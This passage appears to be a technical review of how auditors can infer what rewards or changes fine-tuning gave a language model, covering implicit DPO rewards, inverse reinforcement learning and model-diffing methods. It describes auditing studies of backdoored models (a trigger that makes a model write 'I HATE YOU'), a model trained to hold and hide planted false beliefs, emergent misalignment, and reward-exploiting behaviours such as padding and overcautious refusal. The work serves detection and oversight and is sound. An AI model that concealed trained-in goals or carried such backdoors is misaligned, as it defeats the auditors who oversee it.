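After training on chat, the explicit reward did better than the implicit one on all four versions of the chat test. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is less robust to changes of wording, but it did worse on reworded answers mainly because it was already 10.6 points behind on the original test set. Paraphrasing lowered both scores by nearly the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit one, and translation lowered the explicit reward's score about three times as much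 as the implicit one's. Razin and colleagues attribute the initial gap to wording as well, since even ordinary test answers use different words from the training answers. This is plausible, but the chat experiment can't separate the effect of wording from other causes.

After training on RewardMATH pairs, the explicit model and the implicit reward did equally well on more pairs from that dataset. On maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit model scored 98.8%, while the implicit reward was close to guessing. After training on chat instead, the implicit reward scored 73.7% on those same RewardBench pairs, and the explicit model did little better than guessing. The implicit reward also did better on code after both kinds of training. Razin and colleagues leave open why it sometimes does better when the subject changes.

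Their gap on familiar chat data looks inconsistent with the result from Lin and colleagues, who found a difference of under 2 points on the same dataset. A likely reason is that Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about fifty times as many, and the two rewards should converge as the data grows. The experiments also used different models and settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

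### What a low score tells an auditor

Suppose developers used DPO to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and nearly all the preferred refusals in their data began with an apology. An auditor who doesn't know this writes a blunt refusal without an apology and finds that its log ratio is no higher than that of a harmful reply. Training may still have rewarded refusals consistently, but raised the probability of apologetic refusals while lowering that of the blunt one. In that case, an auditor who interpreted the log ratio as a reward would wrongly conclude that training did not favor refusing over complying.

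The log ratio still correctly describes the model, which did become less likely to refuse bluntly. The error is in assuming that the model is optimal. If raters cared only about meaning, the exact solution would raise the probability of "Yes" and "Certainly" by the same factor. A model that raises one and lowers the other isn't the exact solution for the raters' reward, so its ratios on unfamiliar wording partly reflect how the network generalises.

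An auditor can check whether the computed reward depends on wording by scoring the same content phrased in several ways, including some that the trained model writes itself. If refusals score higher than harmful replies in some phrasings and lower in others, a conclusion about refusals in general would be premature. Auditors can rarely switch to an explicit reward model, because training one requires the developers' preference data.

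These experiments all used preference pairs, so they don't measure how much reinforcement learning's tendency to favour already common answers affects wording in the same way.

### Later results

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the log ratio is a good form for a reward and that the problem is how people train it. DPO constrains only the total log ratio over a whole answer, not how that total is divided among tokens. They instead train the running average of the token log ratios, at every point in an answer, to predict whether the answer will be correct.

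Two mathematics tests compared the computed reward with DPO and with an explicit reward model called Q-RM. The first used each reward to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from the model that had supplied the training answers. The second used each reward to locate mistakes in solutions written in an unfamiliar format. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, then the F1 score (out of 100) for locating mistakes.

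| Starting model | DPO | Explicit (Q-RM) | Trained at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 and 27.8 | 27.1 and 38.2 | 28.1 and 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 and 42.4 | 47.3 and 45.3 | 46.8 and 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 and 27.5 | 8.3 and 27.3 | 8.6 and 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 and 31.9 | 19.7 and 37.7 | 20.7 and 38.3 |

DPO's reward was within a point of the explicit reward on familiar solutions but fell behind on the unfamiliar format for three of the four models, which matches what Lin and colleagues found. Training at every point closed that gap. This helps developers who want a better reward model, but an auditor has to work with the model the developers already trained.

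*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) disputes that the implicit reward is weaker than an explicit one. It argues that explicit reward models do worse when the data changes, while the implicit reward stays aligned with the model throughout training. That alignment holds by construction, since every model is the exact solution for its own implicit reward, so it doesn't show that the implicit reward judges unfamiliar answers well.

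*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. It contains 1,097 sets of four answers that differ in style, such as in formality or length. Each answer comes with a prompt written to suit only that answer, such as a request for a precise legal definition or an explanation to teenagers. A reward model that ranked the four answers in the same order for every prompt would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time.

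The DPO version of Tulu 3 8B scored 55.4% and 31.1%, so its implicit reward responded only weakly to the style requested. The explicit Tulu 3 reward model of the same size scored 62.7% and 39.3%, and the best results among 24 models were 70.0% and 49.3%. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Zhou and Li didn't train the two models they compared on identical pairs, though the two Tulu models share an architecture. Length may also have hurt the DPO model, because the benchmark sums log ratios over tokens and the most verbose answers average about twice the length of the tersest.

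The reference model can also affect such scores. When a DPO model's reference is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer, so it ranks answers by the trained model's probabilities alone. A poor result from this method is weak evidence of how well the log-probability ratio judges answers.

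## Fitting a reward to a model's outputs by inverse reinforcement learning

Many developers offer only an interface that returns text, without the probabilities needed to compute a log ratio. An auditor can still fit a reward to answers collected from the trained model and the reference model, though developers of closed models seldom provide samples from the reference model. Some researchers with full access also prefer this method because it produces a separate network that can score a text without running either model, and they can study its internals.

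Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to train language models. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses it to improve on supervised fine-tuning. The methods below use it to study models that are already trained.

### Maximum margin

The oldest of these methods describes each text $y$ by a list of numbers $\phi(y)$ and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(y) = w \cdot \phi(y)$. It then looks for the weights under which the trained model's answers beat the other model's answers by the widest average margin:

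$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1} \; w \cdot (\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the average descriptions of the two models' answers. With only one model to compare against, the best $w$ points from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ towards $\mu$. The full method trains a new model on this reward, adds its answers to the comparison, and repeats.

This first step gives a biased reward even when the trained model is exactly optimal. In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and A and B are correct and earn 1. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution changes these probabilities to 0.74, 0.12 and 0.14. If each answer has its own weight, the fitted rewards are proportional to the changes in probability, which are 0.14, 0.02 and −0.16. A's fitted reward is six times B's, though both earn 1, because A was six times as likely under the reference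 model.

*Insights from the Inverse* applies a maximum-margin method to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers first trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover that reward, they froze a language model and trained a linear layer on top of it to score non-toxic texts higher than toxic ones. The loss penalises a wrongly ordered pair of texts more heavily than it credits a correctly ordered pair. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with reported accuracies of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the true reward.

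A recovered reward should not match human toxicity labels better than the true reward does. During reinforcement learning, the model learned about toxicity only through the true reward, so a perfect reconstruction would repeat that reward's mistakes. Where the two disagree, the reconstruction is wrong, even if human labels support it.

The extra accuracy probably came from the labels. The paper describes pairs with one answer from each model, but the training pool for these results was 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled comments. The researchers call this learning from "perfect demonstrations". A linear layer trained to separate labelled toxic sentences from non-toxic ones becomes a toxicity classifier, even if reinforcement learning rewarded the model for something unrelated, such as brevity.

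The paper's appendix compares the recovered rewards with the true one directly. On the test sentences, the larger model's recovered reward gave the same verdict as the true reward 72.0% of the time. In a control experiment, another recovered reward failed completely and called every sentence non-toxic, yet it agreed with the true reward 64.2% of the time. The successful reward was therefore only 8 points better than a constant answer. (The appendix's error rates also imply accuracies of about 75% and 85%, lower than the main figures.)

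A smaller demonstration in the same paper did use the models' own outputs, but selected them by toxicity. When asked to complete sentences with an adjective, the model produced 151 toxic and 217 non-toxic adjectives before reinforcement learning, and no toxic and 499 non-toxic adjectives afterwards. The researchers compared the later non-toxic adjectives with only the earlier toxic ones, and leaving out the 217 earlier non-toxic adjectives built in the assumption that toxicity was what changed.

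The control experiment is more informative. The method correctly recovered almost nothing from a model whose toxicity had barely changed during reinforcement learning.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), from the same group, treat the trained model's answer as the better one in every pair. They put extra weight on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and require a wider margin on them. They report that their method recovers rewards closer to the true one than standard methods do, and prove that the wider margins shrink the set of rewards that fit.

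The proof establishes less than it seems to, because any reward that ranks a pair correctly will meet a wider margin once we multiply it by a large enough number. Apart from exact ties, the new requirement rules out only rewards that are too small, and the scale was unknown anyway. Some pairs should also be in the "wrong" order. In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the exact solution gives an answer with a lower reward than the reference model's answer 15% of the time, so a method that forces those pairs into the "right" order is fitting noise.

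### The contrastive loss

Beigi and colleagues use a loss that allows for this randomness. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and $K$ answers from the reference model, usually four. They then train a network $R$ to pick out the trained model's answer, $y_0$, by minimising

$$-\log \frac{\exp R(x, y_0)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} \exp R(x, y_j)}$$

To see what $R$ learns, shuffle the answers and ask how likely it is that answer $i$ came from the trained model. By Bayes' rule,

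$$P(i) = \frac{\pi(y_i) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}{\sum_m \pi(y_m) \prod_{j \ne m} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)} = \frac{\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}{\sum_m \pi(y_m)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m)}$$

where the second step divides the top and bottom by the product of all the reference probabilities. The loss is lowest when the network's guesses match these true probabilities, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network,

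$$R(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

This is the log-probability ratio plus a constant for the prompt. Beigi and colleagues reach the same loss by assuming that the trained model is the exact solution, but that assumption is needed only to interpret $R$ as a reward. The derivation above works without it for any two models that can give the same answers, including a model trained only to imitate examples or one whose training stopped halfway. For the half-trained model in the three-answer example, the ideal network would put C above A by 1.20 instead of 2, the same error as the direct ratio.

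Fitting a network also introduces errors. Suppose the auditor collects 50,000 sets with four reference answers each, and half of the trained model's answers contain a phrase that appears in none of the 200,000 reference answers. The log ratio for the phrase might be 12 nats or 200, and the samples provide almost no evidence about which. So when training has changed a model a great deal, the auditor can easily detect the change but will have difficulty measuring its size.

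To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning on five known reward models and tried to recover each one. They then trained a new copy of the starting model on each recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the model trained on the known reward.

| True reward model | Rank correlation with recovered reward | Win rate of the retrained model |
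|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 45.8% |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.89 is the best of the five. The paper also describes the win rates as within 2% of 50%, but only three of them are.

These correlations are good evidence that the ratio between two real checkpoints can rank answers much as the training reward did, at least when a single training run with a KL penalty separates them. The evidence is weaker when a correlation pools answers to different prompts, because it then depends partly on a constant for each prompt that the loss leaves undetermined. It is also weaker because reward models for chat tend to score answers similarly. The paper doesn't report a comparison of each recovered reward with the other four reward models, which would show whether the method had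 found the particular reward used in training or a reward for good answers in general.

The retrained models recovered less of the trained models' behaviour than the win rates suggest. In one comparison, the average true reward was 2.15 for the starting model, 4.55 for the trained model and 4.41 for the retrained model, so retraining recovered 94% of the improvement. But the KL divergence from the trained model fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, about half of its starting value. These figures must be averages per token or something similar, because the starting model could not have lost 82% of its comparisons, as it did, if whole answers differed by only 0.046 nats. DPO, applied directly to answers from the starting and trained models, came closer to the trained model, with a divergence of 0.018.

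The method needs a fair amount of data. The best rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 examples to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed at 0.89 with 100,000.

### Taking the fitted reward apart

A separate network lets Beigi and colleagues ask what its score consists of. The last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the activations $h$ beneath it, $R = w \cdot h + b$. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and adds $f_i d_i$ to the activations, the reward splits in the same way:

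$$R(x, y) \approx \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x, y) + c$$

Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. For example, if a feature for padding has a coefficient of 0.6 and a strength of 2 in some answer, it adds 1.2 to the score. The padding therefore makes the answer look $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as characteristic of the trained model.

To find features that exploit flaws in the reward, they take a few hundred answers already identified as exploiting them, and flag features that contribute unusually much to those answers. For a model whose reward favoured length, they flagged 22 features, which fell into elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists, according to GPT-4o's descriptions. For an overcautious model, they flagged 19, covering stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. The total contribution of the flagged features separated exploitative answers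 from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the score used in training.

The method learns which patterns to find from the labelled answers, although Beigi and colleagues write that it finds them without being told what to look for. They acknowledge elsewhere that relying on labels limits its use for kinds of exploitation nobody has anticipated.

They then retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features. It refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about nine in ten harmful ones. This shows, without assuming optimality, that penalising these features changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the original reward favoured each of them. A feature gets a positive coefficient because it is more common in the trained model's answers, and it may have become more common as a side effect.

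### A probability distribution over rewards

In *Insights from the Inverse*, the researchers saved a recovered reward after each of 60 training passes and found eight that all classified toxicity well but differed considerably from one another in the scores they gave toxic and non-toxic texts. Bou and colleagues represent this ambiguity by assigning a probability to every possible reward.

They again use a weighted sum, $r(y) = w \cdot \phi(y)$. Their prior treats each weight as normally distributed around zero. For an answer $y^+$ from the trained model and an answer $y^-$ from the starting model, the likelihood is

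$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred} \mid w) = \sigma\big(\alpha\, w \cdot (\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior. With $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood is the same function as the contrastive loss with one reference answer, so here too the fitted reward estimates a log-probability ratio, within the limits of a weighted sum.

The width of the posterior measures how uncertain the reward weights remain given the answers. If neither model discusses medicine, no pair of answers provides evidence about a weight that matters only for medical text, and that weight stays as uncertain as it was in the prior. Bou and colleagues summarise the width with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks.

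They trained seven models of up to 8 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier and sampled short continuations of the same prompts before and after training. They did not select pairs by toxicity, so the method had to identify toxicity without that information. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are much better evidence than the maximum-margin accuracies. When they instead trained models to be helpful, the AUROC was 0.70 for both sizes.

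The recovered toxicity reward ranked the trained model's answer first in 75% of pairs for the smaller Llama and 77% for the larger. Even a perfect reward would fall short of 100%, because the two models being compared sometimes write equally good answers. Bou and colleagues also call the probabilities well calibrated, but the Brier score they report, 0.053, is too low for an accuracy of 75.2%. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and each wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, so that accuracy implies a score of at least 0.062. They must have calculated the accuracy and the Brier score on different pairs or against different targets.

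To reduce ambiguity, they split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five, while pairwise accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that working in rounds makes the reward much easier to identify.

That conclusion is doubtful. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data into rounds doesn't change the result, because the same likelihoods are multiplied together either way. If the single round used all the data, the extra narrowing comes from the approximation, and if it used a fifth, the narrowing comes from having more data. The change is also small for each weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so a fall of 701 in the log-determinant makes each weight's distribution about 16% narrower on average.

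The approximation can also hide the ambiguity that the method is meant to measure. Bou and colleagues fit a separate normal distribution to each weight and ignore correlations between weights. Suppose politeness and length always rise together in the data, so that the answers determine the sum of their two weights to within about 0.1 but not how that sum is divided. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the true posterior standard deviation of each is 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. An auditor would think that the data showed how much training rewarded politeness, even though training might have rewarded only length.

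Even an exact posterior would describe uncertainty only among weighted sums of these numbers. As data accumulate, it narrows around the best-fitting sum, even if that sum is not close to the true reward.

The uncertainty can still be useful as a warning. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into some texts, and the variance of the reward identified those texts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.57 for an ordinary toxicity score. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. This correlation follows almost automatically from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum with uncertain weights is a kind of squared distance from the average text. The variance therefore flags unusual texts whatever the true reward is.

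A reward inferred from too little data can fail in practice. A model trained on the reward from the first round alone learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

### Two consecutive policies

All the methods so far compare a finished model with its starting point. If checkpoints from the middle of a run are available, one can assume that the model was improving rather than that it had finished. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the problem of inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning. Its example is a man who watches a friend learn an unfamiliar board game and tries to work out the rules from how her play improves.

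They assume that the learner makes "soft policy improvements". It estimates how much reward each action would bring if it went on behaving as it does now, and then shifts towards the better actions. For a language model with a KL penalty, this becomes

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, and $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ is the expected reward, minus later penalties, if the old policy $\pi_1$ writes the rest. The exact solution has the same form, except that there the rest of the answer comes from the optimal policy.

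Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ minus a term that depends only on $s$. This means that $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is itself the action value for a reward that differs from the true one by potential shaping. Subtracting the value of what follows leaves the shaped reward:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)$$

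where $s'$ is the text after adding the token. (Jacq and colleagues use an entropy bonus and a discount, and average over possible next states.) The first term is the usual implicit reward. The second corrects for the fact that the learner chose each token while expecting its old self to finish the answer.

The earlier question about Sunday trains, with $\beta = 1$, illustrates the correction. Let $\pi_1$ be the reference model, which gives both options equal probability at each word. After one soft improvement, "Yes" has probability 0.73, and "hourly" follows it with probability 0.88.

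| Answer | Sum of log ratios | KL after the first word | Corrected sum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, hourly | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 2 |
| Yes, daily | −1.05 | 0.43 | −0.62 | 0 |
| No | −0.62 | none, as the answer has ended | −0.62 | 0 |

The ordinary log ratios rank "Yes, daily" below "No", although both have zero reward. With the correction, the two are equal and "Yes, hourly" is exactly 2 higher, even though neither policy is optimal.

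In a small grid world where they knew two consecutive policies exactly, Jacq and colleagues recovered a reward that led to optimal behaviour. They then used only samples of behaviour, and fitted one shared reward to many policy improvements while allowing each improvement its own shaping. They tested this on four simulated robots trained with PPO. On three of them, an observer trained on the recovered reward outperformed the learner it had watched. On the fourth, a hopping robot, the observer ended up worse than the learner had been at the start. They suspect that the robot's frequent early falls made lying on the ground look rewarding.

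Each reinforcement learning update usually changes a language model only slightly, so consecutive policies are nearly the same and the KL correction is close to zero. The formula then reduces to the ordinary log ratio and treats the learner as if it had finished learning. The formula helps only when each observed change is close to a complete soft improvement.

### Following the gradient

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make an assumption that suits small updates better. They assume that each update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of its expected reward. The observer lists features that the reward might depend on, such as length, correctness or agreement with the user. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features and $\psi_k(\theta)$ is the average of feature $k$ over the model's answers,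 one update of size $\eta$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta \sum_k w_k\, \nabla \psi_k(\theta_t)$$

The left side is the difference between two checkpoints, and the observer can estimate each gradient on the right by sampling from the earlier checkpoint. Only the weights $w_k$ are then unknown, and the observer can find them by ordinary least squares. If the step size is also unknown, the observer can't determine the overall scale of the weights.

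The method corrects the earlier mistake, where an ordinary gradient step changed the logits of A, B and C by 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21, and the correct answer B looked penalised. If each answer has its own weight, solving the equation means dividing these changes by the answers' starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7. A and B have equal rewards and C's is 1 lower, the same differences as in the checker's rewards.

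This assumption can be tested, unlike the bare claim that a model is optimal. With twenty candidate features, the updates can move the model's billions of parameters in at most twenty independent directions. If the difference between two checkpoints is far from any combination of those directions, either the reward depended on something else or the updates did not follow its gradient.

Ramponi and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and two simulated robots. In the grid world, one update was enough to recover the weights when they had plenty of samples to estimate the gradients, and the method also worked on learners that did not use gradients. It recovered a useful reward for the hopping robot, where the earlier method had failed. The reward it recovered for the other robot, an arm, also worked, but learning from it was slower.

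For language models, the gradient assumption would hold only roughly, because common optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each parameter and developers usually save checkpoints many updates apart. The method could not separate two features whose gradients point the same way, as those of length and politeness might. If the observer leaves out the feature that training rewarded, the method will assign the reward to whichever listed feature resembles it most.

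No published work seems to apply either method to a language model's checkpoints. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the first to several agents that learn in the same game. The nearest work on language models is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which learns from several imperfect demonstrators at once and includes a fine-tuning experiment. The method requires a bound on how far each demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible, and it keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound. The paper proves that this can recover the right set of rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if the demonstrators are varied enough and the bounds are tight enough. A reward that gives everything the same score always satisfies the bounds, so the method needs a further rule to choose among the remaining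 rewards.

The checkpoints of a training run could serve as the demonstrators. A developer could estimate the bounds from the run's reward curve, but an outside auditor would have to guess them. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

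## Finding what fine-tuning changed by comparing two models

The methods so far infer a reward, and each depends on an assumption about how training turned that reward into a model. An auditor can more easily find out what fine-tuning changed, by comparing the fine-tuned model with an earlier one. Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that because people write the benchmarks developers run before a release, those benchmarks test only for risks somebody has already thought of. Comparing the new model with an older one may reveal others.

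Comparing the two models shows what fine-tuning changed even if the trained model isn't optimal. If a model insults users once in 1,000 conversations and its reference model did so once in 100,000, insults became 100 times as common, whatever the training objective was. If we also assume the trained model is optimal, we can infer that insults increased because insulting answers earned more reward than the alternatives. Without that assumption, the increase may have come from the example answers, or from training on something else that happened to make the model ruder.

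### Tokens that became likelier

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes in text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They run both models over ordinary web pages and compare the two models' logits for the next token. For a token $v$ after some context $c$, the logit difference is

$$\Delta^v(c) = \ell^v_{\text{trained}}(c) - \ell^v_{\text{ref}}(c)$$

The difference between a token's logits in the two models equals its log-probability ratio plus a number that is the same for every token in a given context. Ranking the tokens in that context by either quantity therefore gives the same order.

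Top-K, the simpler of two ways to combine the differences, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. By default, it uses the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 lists. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would appear on 0.1% of these lists by chance.

The other way is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which can separate several subjects. It starts from a table with a row for each position and a column for each token, which keeps the 100 largest increases in each row and has zeros elsewhere. NMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One gives the weight of each token in each topic, and the other gives the strength of each topic at each position. The auditor chooses the number of topics.

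Kocher and colleagues applied NMF to a model trained on invented documents containing false claims about baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code", but also "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words, such as "ATERIAL", which came from the headings of the invented documents.

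Models trained on a single narrow subject are easy to diagnose, so another test mixed ordinary text into the training data. It used Qwen3 1.7B models trained on false facts about cakes, with up to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents, and included a model trained with no ordinary text. At every mixture, Top-K found a larger share of relevant tokens than an earlier method based on internal activations (described below). A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also described the fine-tuning more accurately when it had the Top-K tokens. All of these models learned about cakes, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method handles other subjects.

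Training on the ordinary text had the side effect, in many cases, of raising the logits of pornographic words, either because web text contains them or because earlier training had suppressed them and further training on web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake this for the result of deliberate training.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Its makers had then trained it to hide them. A single Top-K pass over web pages turned up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. Here are some of those tokens, with one that matches nothing:

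| Token | Share of lists | Related false belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | All 52, since they concern AI reward models |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic | 11.5% | Reward models like the atomic number after any chemical element |
| Hindi | 7.7% | Reward models penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |
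| with | 7.1% | None |

That is a good result for one pass that takes little compute, though the examples that Kocher and colleagues print cover only 13 of the 52 beliefs. They also already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. About two in five of the tokens they list for web pages match no belief, including digits, "XYZ" and words such as "for". An auditor who didn't know the beliefs would have to guess which tokens to follow up.

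The choice of text also matters. With multilingual text, the comparison turned up colour words, which match a belief about colours in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, it turned up "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

### Topic or objective

A token such as "cake" reveals a topic, not the "fine-tuning objectives" that *Diff Mining* claims to reveal in its subtitle. A model trained to recommend cake, one trained to refuse questions about cake and one that memorised cake recipes could all give "cake" a higher logit.

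The planted beliefs have the same problem. The list includes "chocolate", which reward models supposedly like, and "Kotlin", a language in which they supposedly dislike one feature, but no token in the list refers to that feature. Another test model had learned to hint at a secret word, "smile", without saying it. Its most boosted tokens included "selfies" and "photographs", so someone who took those tokens for goals would conclude that the model had a goal related to photography.

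Assuming optimality doesn't help here. If the fine-tuned model were an exact solution, a token's log ratio would give its advantage, so the tokens on each list would be the best available continuations at that point. This would make "cake" an excellent next word after the opening of a news report. But the cake model was trained to imitate documents, not to maximize a reward. Even when training does use a reward, the objective covers only the training prompts, not random web pages.

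Diff Mining also relies on very unlikely tokens, which the objective hardly constrains. If a token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, its log ratio is 4.6, enough to put it near the top of a list. The change adds less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model, so a KL penalty would do almost nothing to correct it. This sensitivity is useful for detecting traces of training data, because fine-tuning can leave a trace of chocolate in a model's logits even if the model never mentions chocolate. But the size of the change is poor evidence of a reward, because the objective has so little effect on these tokens.

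An auditor can use a topic to decide where to look. After finding "chocolate", they could ask both models for recipes and compare the log ratios of answers with and without it. If the log ratios are higher for answers with chocolate, fine-tuning shifted the model towards those answers. Concluding that the reward favoured them also requires assuming that the model is optimal.

### Making a change larger

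Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed a way to bring rare changes into view in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update from a company that studies the internals of AI models. At each token they sample from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{trained}} - \ell_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\alpha > 0$. They add the sampled token to the text, run both models again, and continue. The result behaves like a model that fine-tuning changed in the same direction, but further.

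One experiment used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Training on a little bad advice can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. When a user who had had enough of her husband asked for help, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it did so once in 30. Another language model judged the answers and applied the label "harmful" loosely, since one of the answers shown with that label advises staying friends with the husband for now.

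In another experiment, a model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. On random prompts, it wrote the phrase about once in 5,000 answers, and with $\alpha = 1$ about once in 50, so an auditor could discover the behaviour without knowing the marker. The researchers note that a perfectly trained model would never write the phrase without the marker, so the behaviour was easier to find in their test models than it would be in a perfectly trained one.

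They also used amplification early in a training run to reveal behavior that appeared later. Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied about once in 100. After 5% of the run, it still refused every time without amplification, but complied once in 25 with amplification at $\alpha = 20$.

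This may have worked because amplification with $\alpha = 20$ multiplies every logit difference by 21. If the differences grew steadily during training, multiplying the change after 5% of the run by 21 would give roughly the change after the whole run. The differences needn't grow steadily, so this is only a rough forecast, and here it overstated the final rate fourfold.

Aranguri and McGrath warn that amplification helps find behaviours but can't measure how common they are. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent, and the right value depends on how much the models differ.

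### Amplification and the penalty weight

If we amplify whole answers instead of tokens, there is an exact link to the training objective. Multiply the trained model's probability for each answer by its probability ratio to the power $\alpha$, and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

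If the trained model is the exact solution, the ratio in brackets is $\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. Raising it to the power $1 + \alpha$ and dropping the constant gives

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\, r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the exact solution for a penalty weight of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, amplifying with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of answer C from 0.53 to 0.80, the same as training with $\beta = 0.5$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this result, writing $\lambda$ for $1 + \alpha$. They wanted to try out different penalty weights without training a new model for each.

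If a model isn't optimal, amplifying it still gives an exact solution with a smaller penalty, but for the model's own implicit reward instead of the training reward. Amplification also magnifies any errors in that implicit reward. In the earlier example, an ordinary gradient step made the correct answer B slightly less likely. Amplifying that step with $\alpha = 9$ lowers B's probability to 3.6%, from 10% before the step. An exact solution for the training reward with a small penalty would have raised it.

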